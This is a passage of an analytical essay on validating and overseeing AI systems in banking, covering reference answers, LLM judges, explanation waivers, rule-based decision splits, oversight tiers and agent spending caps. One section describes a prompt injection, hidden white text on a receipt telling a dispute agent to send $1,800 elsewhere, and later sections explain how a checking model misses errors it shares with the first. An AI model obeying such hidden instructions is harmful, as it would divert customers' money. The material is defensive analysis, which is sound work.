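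The reference answers are the weakest part of the method. Banks have long checked scorecards against repayment records, but someone refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it, so banks can't use those records to identify wrongful refusals. The bank could instead ask two underwriters to decide each sampled file without seeing the system's answer, and a third to settle disagreements. Suppose their answers are wrong in 3% of files because they all misread the same lending policy, and the system's prompt contains the same misreading. The system would match all 299 answers, and the bank would report an error rate below 1% when the real one was about 3%, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix.

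Some outputs have no single correct answer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a finding by Singapore's financial regulator that banks may struggle to find reliable answers for testing newer uses of generative AI. Many firms therefore use a second language model to grade the first. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) list the faults of these judges, which tend to favour the first answer presented, longer answers, and answers from their own model family. Using several judges is only a partial remedy, because they can all miss the same errors. Payzun and colleagues recommend reversing the order of the answers and calibrating the judges against examples that people have scored. They also want banks to report the worst failures separately, because a good average can hide a rare but serious one, and to retest whenever the model, prompt or retrieval software changes.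 They work for Prometeia, a consultancy with experience of validating such systems, so they have some interest in thorough validation, but the faults they list are well documented elsewhere.

A bank can also measure the wrong thing accurately. *A Methodology for Assessing the Risk of Metric Failure in LLMs* (2025) discusses lawsuits against the American health insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth over automated refusals of claims, and suggests that the systems may have been optimised for speed or cost without regard to whether the refusals were medically appropriate. Such a system could meet all its targets while refusing claims inappropriately.

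Outcome testing serves the supervisor's purpose well and, with subgroup checks, helps to detect discrimination, but it is of almost no use to a refused applicant. If a bank makes 100,000 decisions a year with an error rate of 0.9%, it gets 900 of them wrong, and a refused applicant can't learn from the test results whether hers was one of them.

### Accepting less explanation for better performance

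Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. They make a careful case for sometimes accepting less explanation:

1. Guidance on models expects firms to understand how a model reaches its results, and complex AI models may be unable to meet that expectation if supervisors apply it strictly.
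2. The guidance is also stricter for riskier models and counts complexity as a risk, so it demands the most explanation from the models least able to provide it.
3. Prohibiting those models could deprive banks and insurers of better ways to manage risk and serve customers.
4. Supervisors should therefore consider allowing a model that falls short on explanation if it performs much better than simpler ones.

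CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, also concludes in a commentary that strict application would effectively ban the most advanced models.

The proposal would still normally require explanations for important decisions. Firms would use either models that people can follow or a suite of explanation methods, and developers would have to justify a complex model by comparing it with a simpler one in varied scenarios. A model could get a waiver only if it was "unambiguously and significantly better" and its shortfall in explanation was limited. Supervisors would also consider how risky the use was. A firm with a waiver might have to test often whether the model gives consistent results, sometimes through an outside party. It might also have to monitor the model's outputs and strengthen data controls and human oversight. It could also install circuit breakers, which stop the model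 automatically in extreme conditions. If the use could seriously harm customers or the firm, the firm would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

These conditions suit a gradient-boosted credit model better than a language model. A language model's shortfall in explainability is hard to call limited, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say it may confine language models to low-risk activities. Proving better performance also requires reliable reference answers. Human oversight is a doubtful substitute for explanation because reviewers in experiments often miss errors. The paper reports no trial of the scheme. It also cites an alternative view from Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models don't always predict better than interpretable ones.

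The proposal is more convincing for capital models. Banks must hold capital against possible losses, and some use their own models to calculate how much. A bank whose model understates its risks may hold too little. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worry that banning complex AI models for this purpose would remove the incentive to develop good ones, so they suggest allowing them only for certain types of risk and exposure, or with a stricter output floor.

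An output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Under Basel III, the international rules on bank capital, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard methods. If the standard methods give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. A supervisor might set the floor at 85% for models that nobody can fully explain, and the bank would then have to use €85 billion. The floor limits the damage from a faulty model without requiring anyone to understand it, but a bank whose €60 billion estimate was right would hold more capital than it needed.

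Refused applicants have no equivalent protection. A lender could offer something similar by letting the model approve applications but not refuse them, and using a scorecard to decide the rest. Most of the model's mistakes would then cost the lender money rather than deny an applicant a loan, although a borrower who is lent more than she can repay also suffers.

The main objection to the waiver is that supervisors would be giving up something that belongs to customers. A more accurate model benefits the bank and its other customers, but the person who receives no usable reason has not agreed to go without one. Supervisors also cannot waive a statute, and Regulation B has no exception for lenders whose models are accurate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that existing guidance on models doesn't explicitly cover a firm's responsibilities to affected customers.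 They want it to include simple explanations and channels for complaints and redress. They point to Singapore's principles, under which customers should be able to ask about AI-driven decisions, appeal against them and request a review. But they accept that a lack of explainability would limit what firms could offer customers.

Practitioners may believe the rules are stricter than they are. In interviews for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), a consultant who certifies AI systems described explainability as a condition of approval, and two other participants said that the European Central Bank and European Banking Authority do not allow black-box models in decision-making. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, however, report that some authorities implicitly allow AI in capital calculations or recognise that firms may be using it. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate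 its capital for credit risk.

The objection is not decisive in principle, because customers also lose when a lender uses a worse model. For example, a scorecard might wrongly refuse 40 of every 1,000 applicants, with explanations that help 10 of them get the decision corrected. A complex model might wrongly refuse 15, none of whom could tell what went wrong, but that would still leave 15 people wrongly refused instead of 30. A legislature might reasonably prefer that result, especially if it also gave the 15 another way to challenge the decision. But some of those 15 might have got a loan under the scorecard, and a supervisor writing guidance for banks seems the wrong body to decide that they should bear the loss.

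### Accounts of the whole system

The AI Consortium, a forum co-chaired by the Bank of England and the FCA, has spent a year examining what explainability should mean for generative AI. Its members come mostly from banks, insurers, technology firms and universities. Their views do not represent those of their employers or the regulators, and do not indicate future policy.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) for October record that one of the Consortium's workshops adopted an outcomes-focused definition because members found that people used "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" interchangeably. Some members thought the industry should worry less about definitions and build models that were explainable from the start. By June 2026 the workshop had settled on a definition centred on understanding decision-making and whether systems behave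 as intended, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for that month. Its members used a case study in quality assurance to show how a firm could meet this definition through human involvement, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) and auditable records of decisions.

Workshop members also argued for assessing the whole system, because most uses combine several models and other components that firms or vendors can update independently. They wanted firms to test the components separately and together, and to document how they interact. This matters because a system can be less reliable than any of its components. If three components each work correctly 98% of the time, and a failure in any one spoils the result, the system will be right only about 94% of the time if the failures are independent.

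A system-level account can sometimes give the true reason for a wrong decision even if no one examines the language model. In a hypothetical case, a bank lowers its minimum monthly income from €2,400 to €2,100, but the retrieval software still supplies the old policy. Given that text, the model correctly refuses an applicant who earns €2,200. A record of the retrieved text would reveal the fault in minutes, and the bank could confirm it by rerunning the applicant's file with only the policy changed. Payzun and colleagues recommend this kind of replay to trace a failure to the component that caused it.

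The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February report that one member went further and argued that language models can offer traceability because people can follow their reasoning. People can trace which documents a system retrieved and which tools it called, because ordinary software can log both. It is much less certain that they can trace an answer through the reasoning a model writes, which often leaves out what influenced the answer.

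The outcomes-based definition counts a system as explainable when its owner can show that it behaves as intended. A bank could meet this definition with good test results and still be unable to give a refused applicant a reason. Another member said in February that explaining a system's overall behaviour differs from explaining one decision. The workshop's definition seems better suited to explaining overall behaviour.

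Members had a practical reason to want a more flexible approach. In June they told the regulators that firms often classify generative systems as high-risk under the Bank of England's principles for model risk, which can make it hard to apply controls in proportion to the risk. An assistant that searches internal manuals might then get the same scrutiny as one that assesses borrowers. The workshop suggested letting firms consider mitigating factors. The complaint is plausible, although this change would also save firms money. The Bank of England has not endorsed these ideas, and the co-chairs said in June that the workshops' conclusions would appear in a final publication later in 2026.

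### Letting the model read and a rule decide

A bank can avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to extract facts from documents, then making the decision with a scorecard or written rule. This follows Rudin's advice to use models that people can understand, while keeping a language model for the documents that a scorecard cannot process.

Take an applicant who wants a loan that would cost her €250 a month. She earns €2,000 from an office job and €600 from a weekend job, and already repays €500 a month on other debts. The bank refuses anyone whose total repayments would exceed 35% of income, and she passes all its other tests. A language model reads her payslips and bank statements and fills in a form. Ordinary software then applies the rule:

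- If the form includes both jobs, her repayments are €750 out of €2,600, or 28.8%, and she gets the loan.
- If the model misses the weekend job, they are €750 out of €2,000, or 37.5%, and the bank refuses her.

The bank can truthfully write in its refusal letter that her repayments were too high for her recorded income. Anyone can redo the division, and the same form always gives the same result. But the recorded income is wrong, so the decision is mistaken even though the bank can give the exact reason for it.

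| Step | What the bank can establish exactly | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| The model extracts her income | The page that each figure came from | It misreads a payslip or misses a job |
| The model labels the weekend job as permanent or temporary | The label and the sentence cited for it | The judgement behind the label may be wrong |
| Software applies the 35% rule | The whole calculation | The rule may be unfair or out of date |
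| The model writes the letter | The reason that the software supplied | It may change the reason or add another |

The label in the second step matters if the bank ignores temporary income. The weekend contract might run for six months and be renewable, and the model would have to classify it as temporary or not, for reasons that would again be hard to establish. The bank gains less from the split as the form requires more judgement, and a field for "overall creditworthiness" would leave the whole decision to the model.

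If a model extracts 12 fields for a form and gets each one right 99% of the time, about 11% of forms will contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. Many of these errors won't change the result. Extraction errors are also easier to test for than wrongful refusals, because two people who read the same payslip will almost always agree on the salary, so the bank can get reliable reference answers. Omissions are harder to notice. A link to the office payslip proves that the €2,000 is genuine but doesn't reveal that the model missed another payslip. To find omissions, the bank would need people to read some complete files.

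The best evidence that this design works in practice comes from tourism. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a pricing system at a Chinese state-owned company with more than 1,000 active pricing policies. A language model converts each policy into a tree of conditions, which staff can read and edit, and every path through the tree leads to one price. Automatic checks block any tree with missing fields, implausible prices or contradictory rules. When an order arrives, usually as a screenshot of a chat, the model extracts the facts, selects the matching path, and points to the words in the order that support its choice. Fixed code then calculates the total.

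The system handled 3,960 orders in six months. The time per order fell from about ten minutes to under two, and the order team shrank from 15–20 people to 3. Staff had to edit the list of items in nearly half the cases, partly because travellers' plans had changed since the original message. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed the system for frequent human correction, and a bank working with untidy documents would probably need to do the same. The model still chooses which path applies, so the design removes arithmetic mistakes but leaves some judgement to the model. Errors are also less serious in this setting, since a wrong price for a cable car does less harm than a wrongful refusal of a mortgage.

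Other versions of the split use the model at different stages. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) have the model write decision rules once, as readable code that then runs on structured data without the model. A bank could examine those rules before using them, which takes far less work than examining each decision, although a readable rule can still be unfair. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a prototype at Austria's Erste Bank that extracts rules from internal lending policies and checks corporate loan applications against them for exceptions, missing information and possible violations. Such a tool can help account managers find problems before anyone decides on the loan.

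A language model can also put a decision into words after another system has made it. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) compared explanations of a credit model written by language models that were given a ranking of the factors with explanations by language models that had to infer the ranking. It concluded that language models are best used to narrate a ranking that people can audit, and should not replace the method that produces it. This limit is useful for systems trained to write appealing explanations. For example, the training method in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* rewarded correct loan decisions and features of tone such as readability and politeness, but had no separate reward for naming the factors that actually determined the decision.

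The split suits public benefits particularly well, because legislation often already states the rule and the hard part is finding the facts. It suits court judgments much less, because a judgment may depend on whether a witness was believable, which a model can't extract from a document the way it can extract the date of a contract.

In June the AI Consortium also discussed "execution boundaries", which separate a language model's uncertain reasoning from the fixed actions that software carries out. Members thought firms already had much of the technology to build such controls. A lender applies the same idea when it keeps a language model away from the final decision.

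### Reasons that a customer can challenge

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that organisations should tell people what would have changed an automated decision, without having to explain how the model works internally. These counterfactual statements were meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think they may suit ordinary customers better than technical explanations. Their example is a mortgage that a lender would have approved if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower.

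If a written rule makes the decision, the bank can calculate exactly what would have changed the result. For example, the applicant whose weekend job was missed would have passed with a monthly income of €2,143, or with repayments €50 lower. If a language model makes the decision itself, the bank can usually say only that a change would have made refusal less likely.

Both statements about income and repayments are true, and the bank can choose which to send. Advice to cut her repayments by €50 would not help her discover the missing job, but a letter that said "we used a monthly income of €2,000" would alert her at once. Participants in the FCA's experiment were also good at spotting a false record but much worse at noticing bad logic. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA research note on AIs role in credit*, a law firm's summary, sensibly concludes that firms should test explanatory material by measuring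 how well consumers judge decisions, rather than relying on what consumers say about the material.

Counterfactual statements also go out of date. By the time the applicant finds extra work and applies again in six months, the bank may have lowered its limit from 35% to 30%. She also cannot tell from the statement whether the limit is fair, or whether the bank waived it for somebody else.

Citing evidence for each fact makes these statements easier to contest. The letter could list the income, debts and late payments that the bank used, with the document and page for each. Public bodies and courts can do the same with findings of fact. As with extraction, citations are more useful for catching errors in what the system included than for catching what it left out. But the customer can notice that her weekend job is missing, which the bank's reviewer may not know about.

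A decision record lets someone investigate a decision later. For a generative system, it should contain the documents the system received, the model version, the instructions, any retrieved policy, the extracted facts, the output and any changes made by staff. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) describes a system for small-business lending that records the model's activity on decentralised platforms and audits it automatically, while human underwriters make the decisions. Storing copies of a record on several computers makes it harder to alter unnoticed. That would help in a dispute over whether the bank later changed its reasons, but an unaltered record can still state the applicant's income incorrectly. A bank that rents its model may also be unable to rerun the decision once the vendor retires that version.

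None of this helps an applicant unless somebody will reconsider her case. A right to a fresh decision would let her correct the facts and have someone decide again, ideally without seeing the first result, which could anchor them. Neither she nor the bank would have to know why the model refused her. Running the same model again would not be a genuine reconsideration. If it refuses her file 75% of the time, three more runs would give her a 58% chance of at least one approval with no change in the facts.

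Offering fresh decisions can be practical because only some people ask for one. In a hypothetical example, a bank refuses 10,000 applicants a year, 300 of them wrongly. If 20% of those 300 ask for a fresh decision, and 5% of the others do, the bank gets 545 requests. At 15 minutes each, they take about 136 hours. Wrongful refusals make up 11% of the requests but only 3% of all refusals, so reviewers spend their time on cases where errors are more common. Even if they correct 50 of the 60 wrongful refusals they see, another 250 remain. Of these, 240 affect people who never asked, and the bank would have to find them through its own sampling.

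## Proposals to replace case-by-case human approval

Some controls have to work before an output takes effect, because some errors may be impossible to undo. An applicant wrongly refused by a bank can ask for a new decision, but a customer may never recover savings that an AI agent sent to a fraudster. The usual control is for a person to approve every draft, although reviewers in experiments often miss errors and add new ones. The alternatives range from rules that tie a person more closely to each output, as the rules for lawyers do, to systems in which one model checks another and people read very little.

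### Answering for every statement

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court document certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, she believes its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the signer could not delegate this responsibility, so a court could punish her but not her firm. Since 1993 the firm has ordinarily shared the responsibility.

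A bank employee who approves a refusal letter confirms that she agrees with a recommendation, often after reading only the model's summary of the file. By contrast, a lawyer who signs a brief adopts each statement in it as her own, whether a language model, a client or a junior colleague wrote it. She can also check the statements without knowing anything about the model, for example by looking up a quotation in the judgment it cites.

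The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. In one example, a lawyer uses a language model to summarise a large number of long contracts. If she has already compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the contracts and found them accurate, she doesn't necessarily have to read all the others, though she remains responsible for the result. This is a form of outcome testing, and its value depends on the sample size. If she checks 30 contracts and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 9.5%, which would mean 38 bad summaries among the next 400.

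Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for what they issue. It lists summarising long texts as a potentially useful task for AI, but advises against using AI for legal research or legal analysis. Judges face less pressure than lawyers, because an appeal may correct a judgment but will rarely lead to a fine for the judge.

Lawyers have kept citing invented cases in court filings while rules like these were in force. This doesn't prove that the rules fail, because nobody knows how many more such cases lawyers would have cited without them. The time this checking takes is a bigger problem for banks. An employee who spends ten minutes on each refusal letter, tracing every statement in it, can sign about 45 letters in a working day and still can't confirm the statement about why the model recommended refusal.

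### Sorting uses by consequence

The OCC would focus human attention on the uses where failure does the most harm. Its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (4 November 2026) introduced a framework to help examiners assess how banks use generative systems and agents. The agency took the term "Super Intelligence" from an executive order and now uses it for AI, covering both ordinary and advanced tools.

The OCC's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse become more serious. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, the authority it gives the software and the degree of human oversight, regardless of how technically sophisticated the system is. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

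The framework has sixteen components in six groups. The table applies them to a hypothetical agent that handles disputed card payments. Two components, cybersecurity and the rules on human involvement, each belong to two groups, but the table lists each only once.

| Group | Components | What a bank might settle for its dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | It may credit a customer provisionally but not close her account |
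| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | How much a wrong rejection would cost her, and whether the bank could undo it |
| Control | Human in the loop and on the loop; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity | Which steps need a person's approval, and which records the agent can open |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Which executive answers for the agent, and which errors she hears about |
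| Resilience | Operational resilience | How staff would handle disputes if the agent stopped |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | Whether someone outside the team has tried to make it fail |

The OCC's framework lets a bank put people in the loop for some uses and on the loop for others. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a person on the loop must monitor the system actively and have both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. If an agent takes 1,200 actions an hour, the person monitoring it has three seconds for each, so she has that ability only if software flags the actions that need her attention.

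The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank could consider factors such as how serious and reversible a decision is, how it affects customers, how sensitive the data are and what permissions the system has. A bank might sort the dispute agent's tasks into three tiers, letting it look up transactions without approval, having someone monitor the provisional credits it grants, and requiring a person to approve any final rejection of a claim.

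Sorting AI uses into tiers carries risks. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns that classification errors in supervision can compound over time. Its example is the AAA credit rating, which markets and regulators in the early 2000s treated as a sign of low risk for both ordinary corporate debt and complicated securities built from mortgage debt. A bank that sorts its own AI uses also saves money each time it chooses a lower tier. And a use can look harmless when each case is considered alone, even though 40,000 wrongly charged fees of $25 add up to $1 million.

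The framework gives examiners little power to correct such mistakes. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks, which need not use it to assess themselves. According to Sanneh's *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (2026), the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had already finalised a rule in September that raises the threshold for formal supervisory criticism and leaves banks more responsible for managing risk. An examiner who thinks a bank has put its dispute agent in the wrong tier may therefore find it hard to insist on a change.

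Still, the framework partly fills a gap. After the agencies excluded generative systems from SR 26-2 in April, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argued that they were right to remove a framework that did not fit, but that putting nothing in its place was risky. In May, according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026), the OCC supported a "measured approach" that kept human oversight in banks' workflows. The new framework is more specific about when to use that oversight.

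Lawyers are already treating the framework as a guide for banks, despite its status. In PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026), Alexander Boyd of the law firm Polsinelli advises banks to document what their AI tools may do, what customer data the tools can access and who can shut them down. He considers this documentation particularly important for agents that can change account records or execute transactions. The framework is only a month old, so it is too early to know whether these measures reduce errors.

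### Two schemes for adjusting oversight

Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes three tiers of oversight, based on risk, for agents that write software in regulated firms. In the strictest tier, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes any code, and later authorises the release. In the middle tier, the agent writes and tests the code by itself, and a person approves the release. In the lightest tier, the agent releases the code, and software monitors the result.

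A fixed procedure assigns each task to a tier based on whether the code affects a function that the regulator requires humans to oversee, how close the code is to customers, whether the firm can undo the change, and how sensitive the data are. A change to the credit approval threshold goes to the strictest tier, a new transfer screen in a banking app to the middle tier, and an extra field in an internal log to the lightest.

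Kang describes the procedure as fail-safe, meaning that it assigns a task to the strictest tier when there is uncertainty about the task, but the published version does not always do this. It assigns code that directly affects customers to the middle tier before checking how reliable the information about that code is. If the bank's register wrongly lists a piece of customer-facing code as irrelevant to credit approval, the procedure never reaches the check that might have caught the mistake. The bank could fix this by putting that check first. The procedure can also assign an irreversible change to the lightest tier, even one involving personal data, if the software is internal and unconnected to the regulated functions.

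A type of task can move to a lighter tier after at least 20 consecutive clean releases if reviewers have rejected fewer than 5% and the compliance staff agree. Twenty is a small number, because even if 5% of releases were faulty and the bank noticed every fault, there would be a 36% chance of 20 clean releases in a row.

Nobody has tried the scheme in a working bank. Kang used a mathematical model of productivity to estimate that it would preserve between 84% and 97% of the speed of coding agents. The claim that it covers 9 of 10 relevant areas in the Bank of Thailand's AI policy is based on Kang's own reading of that policy.

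Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, would let a bank give an agent only as much authority as it can later account for. Han distinguishes four levels: the agent assists, recommends, acts with approval or acts autonomously. A higher level requires more evidence about how the agent reached each decision. The "verifiability gap" for a decision is

gap = max(0, verification required − verification available).

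If a bank can supply more evidence than an auditor needs, the gap is zero. Evidence has no natural unit, so the formula is more an illustration of the idea than a measurement.

Several studies examine how the evidence gets lost. In an experiment on credit data, a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the threshold, so an auditor with only the updated model could not reproduce her earlier refusal. Another study found that a provider's updates can prevent a bank from recreating past decisions even if the bank itself has changed nothing. A third found that a system can give perfectly repeatable answers on real credit applications after it has lost the ability to tell applicants apart, as would a system that refused everyone.

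Han concludes that a bank should reauthorise an agent whenever there is a material change in the model, the arrangement of agents or the evidence the bank keeps. The studies support the claim that evidence goes out of date, but do not test whether reauthorisation leads to better decisions. Reauthorisation may take little extra work, because a bank that has spent 75 hours preparing reference answers for 299 files can rerun the same files after each update, as long as its lending policy stays the same.

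### One person answerable for the whole process

In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, call human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They want firms to allocate responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as firms would have done before the technology arrived. Michael Hsu, a former head of the OCC, thinks that repeated approvals cause fatigue and a false sense of security, according to StationLM's *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says*.

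A process can fail in places that an approver never sees. In a card dispute, software finds the transaction, retrieves the bank's policy, asks the shop for a receipt and passes everything to a model, which drafts a reply. The person who approves the reply sees only the last step. An executive who is accountable for the whole dispute process has a reason to care about the other steps, and about complaints from customers who gave up before they got a reply.

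Britain already holds individual managers accountable through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016. If a bank breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can penalise the senior manager responsible for that area, but it must show that she did not take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. She therefore does not have to guarantee that every AI output is right.

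Regulators have used the regime to fine at least one executive over a technology failure. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their money or to online banking. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to ensure the bank's main supplier was ready. Most banks depend on a vendor's assurances about language models in much the same way. Abarca had a good deal of control over the project, unlike a junior employee who is blamed for a machine's failure.

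It is less clear that such liability improves decisions. The fine came five years after the failure, and TSB had to compensate its customers separately. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's own 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour, but firms are unlikely to tell their supervisor otherwise.

Psychological research suggests that the effect of accountability depends on what people have to answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who had to account for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation bias errors. Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) found that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people know in advance that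 they will have to justify how they reached a decision to an audience whose opinion they can't guess. People who learn this only after committing to a decision tend to defend it.

Liability therefore seems more likely to help if it begins before the bank buys the system and covers how the executive chose and tested it. It could also produce a lot of defensive paperwork, since the easiest way for executives to prove they took reasonable steps is to file a document about each one.

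### Limits on what an agent can do

A bank can build limits into the software around an AI agent, since the executive accountable for the agent does not monitor it around the clock. These limits could apply, for example, when a customer of an American bank reports that she never made a $180 debit card payment to a furniture shop.

The agent reads her message and looks up the payment. It has permission to see her card transactions, ask the shop's bank for a receipt and request a provisional credit. It cannot access her savings account or change her address, even if it makes a mistake or receives a malicious instruction.

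Next, the agent decides that she should get her money back while the bank investigates. The model cannot move money, so it fills in a form with the customer, the transaction and the amount. Ordinary software then checks that the payment exists, that she hasn't already had a credit for it and that the amount is no more than $180. The software credits her account only if all three checks pass.

This separation can stop a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. For example, someone at the shop might add a line of white text to the receipt telling the agent to send $1,800 to another account. The model may well follow the instruction, but the software rejects the request because the form has no field for another account and the amount exceeds the disputed payment. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) tested a more elaborate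 form of this separation. An agent with provable protection against certain attacks completed 77% of test tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. That loss is modest, though a bank's own tasks might be harder to divide up.

Spending caps limit the losses from mistakes that pass these checks. The bank might allow $200 per dispute, $500 per customer each month and $20,000 a day in total. The monthly cap stops a fraudster from splitting a large false claim into many small ones, and the daily cap sets the most the bank can lose before someone reviews the figures in the morning.

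The bank can also reverse the credit. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments, generally gives a bank ten business days to investigate a reported error, or up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the customer. If the shop proves that she bought the sofa, the bank can take the $180 back after notifying her.

These limits protect the bank better than they protect the customer. An agent that wrongly rejects claims spends nothing, so it never reaches a cap. The bank could fix this by letting the agent grant provisional credits but not reject claims. If the agent credits 700 of every 1,000 disputes and passes the other 300 to staff, who take 15 minutes over each, staff spend 75 hours instead of the 250 they would need to review all 1,000. An employee can then write the explanation that Regulation E requires when a bank concludes that no error occurred.

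The limits also can't detect a bad judgement within the agent's permissions. If the shop's receipt falsely states that the customer collected the sofa in person and showed identification, the agent may pass this to staff as a fact, and no cap or form would reveal the lie. Cognitive World's *Agentic AI Fails in the Layer SR 26-2 Left to You* proposes a "deterministic gate" that either permits each material decision, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and argues that this would make full automation defensible. Such a gate would apply its rules consistently, but to whatever facts it received, including false ones about the sofa.

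Finally, the bank needs a way to halt the agent. Software might stop it automatically if it grants 60 credits in an hour when the usual number is 20. The ten-day clock keeps running for every customer in the queue during a halt, so the bank must keep enough staff who still know how to handle disputes by hand, which reduces the savings from using an agent. Customers also need to know where their claims stand. Britain's FCA warned in a statement on agentic AI that firms must communicate transparently (reported in O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*).

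The best evidence for automatic limits comes from software that predates generative AI. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, made about 4 million unintended trades in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the account in which the trades built up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Staff saw that something was wrong and spent those minutes looking for the cause. One of their attempted repairs made the problem worse. An automatic cap would have prevented most of the loss even if nobody understood the fault.

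### Machines that check machines

A bank could also have a second model check every output of the first and send only the doubtful ones to people. The second model is cheap to run and, unlike a human reviewer, does not tire after half an hour. However, people would no longer review most individual cases.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, published a non-binding toolkit in May 2026 that supervisors could use to examine such arrangements. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026) describes its three layers: areas of risk, tools for overseeing firms, and indicators for tracking how they use AI. The toolkit applies to every type of AI system, from older machine learning to agents. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) adds that the tools cover governance, outside suppliers, disclosure and record-keeping, and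 come with sample questions for supervisors to ask.

Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk* quotes a warning in IOSCO's AI supervisory toolkit about new risks, which range from "hallucination and explainability challenges" to problems of autonomy and control. Hallucinations are statements a model makes up. The toolkit also covers firms' dependence on a small number of AI providers, according to A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026). That dependence could seriously weaken machine checking, because if a bank rents both of its models from one vendor, they may share the same weaknesses.

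If the first model gets 20 of every 1,000 drafts wrong and the second catches 90% of errors, only 2 wrong drafts get through, provided the two make mistakes independently. But if both misread the same clause of the lending policy, and that clause accounts for 12 of the 20 errors, the second model will approve all 12. It catches about 7 of the other 8, so about 13 wrong drafts get through. The bank would find few disagreements between the models and might conclude that the system was working well.

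Different models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Choosing the second model from another vendor therefore helps less than it seems to.

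The problem predates language models. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program separately, then ran each version on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Some parts of a task are harder than others, and different programmers make mistakes in the same places.

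Giving the checker different information is probably a better remedy than using a different model. One model could read the customer's letter and payslips while the other reads only her bank statements, and the bank could compare the incomes they find. If the payslips show income from a weekend job that the statements don't, a person should review the difference. Ordinary software should do any check it can, such as adding up repayments, since it doesn't share a language model's faults.

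People still have to read some of the drafts on which both models agree, because the models may have made the same error. A bank that reads only the disagreements will miss its 12 misread files. A random sample of 100 agreed drafts would contain only one or two of them on average, so the bank would need several days of sampling to notice a pattern.

### Where individual approval is worth keeping

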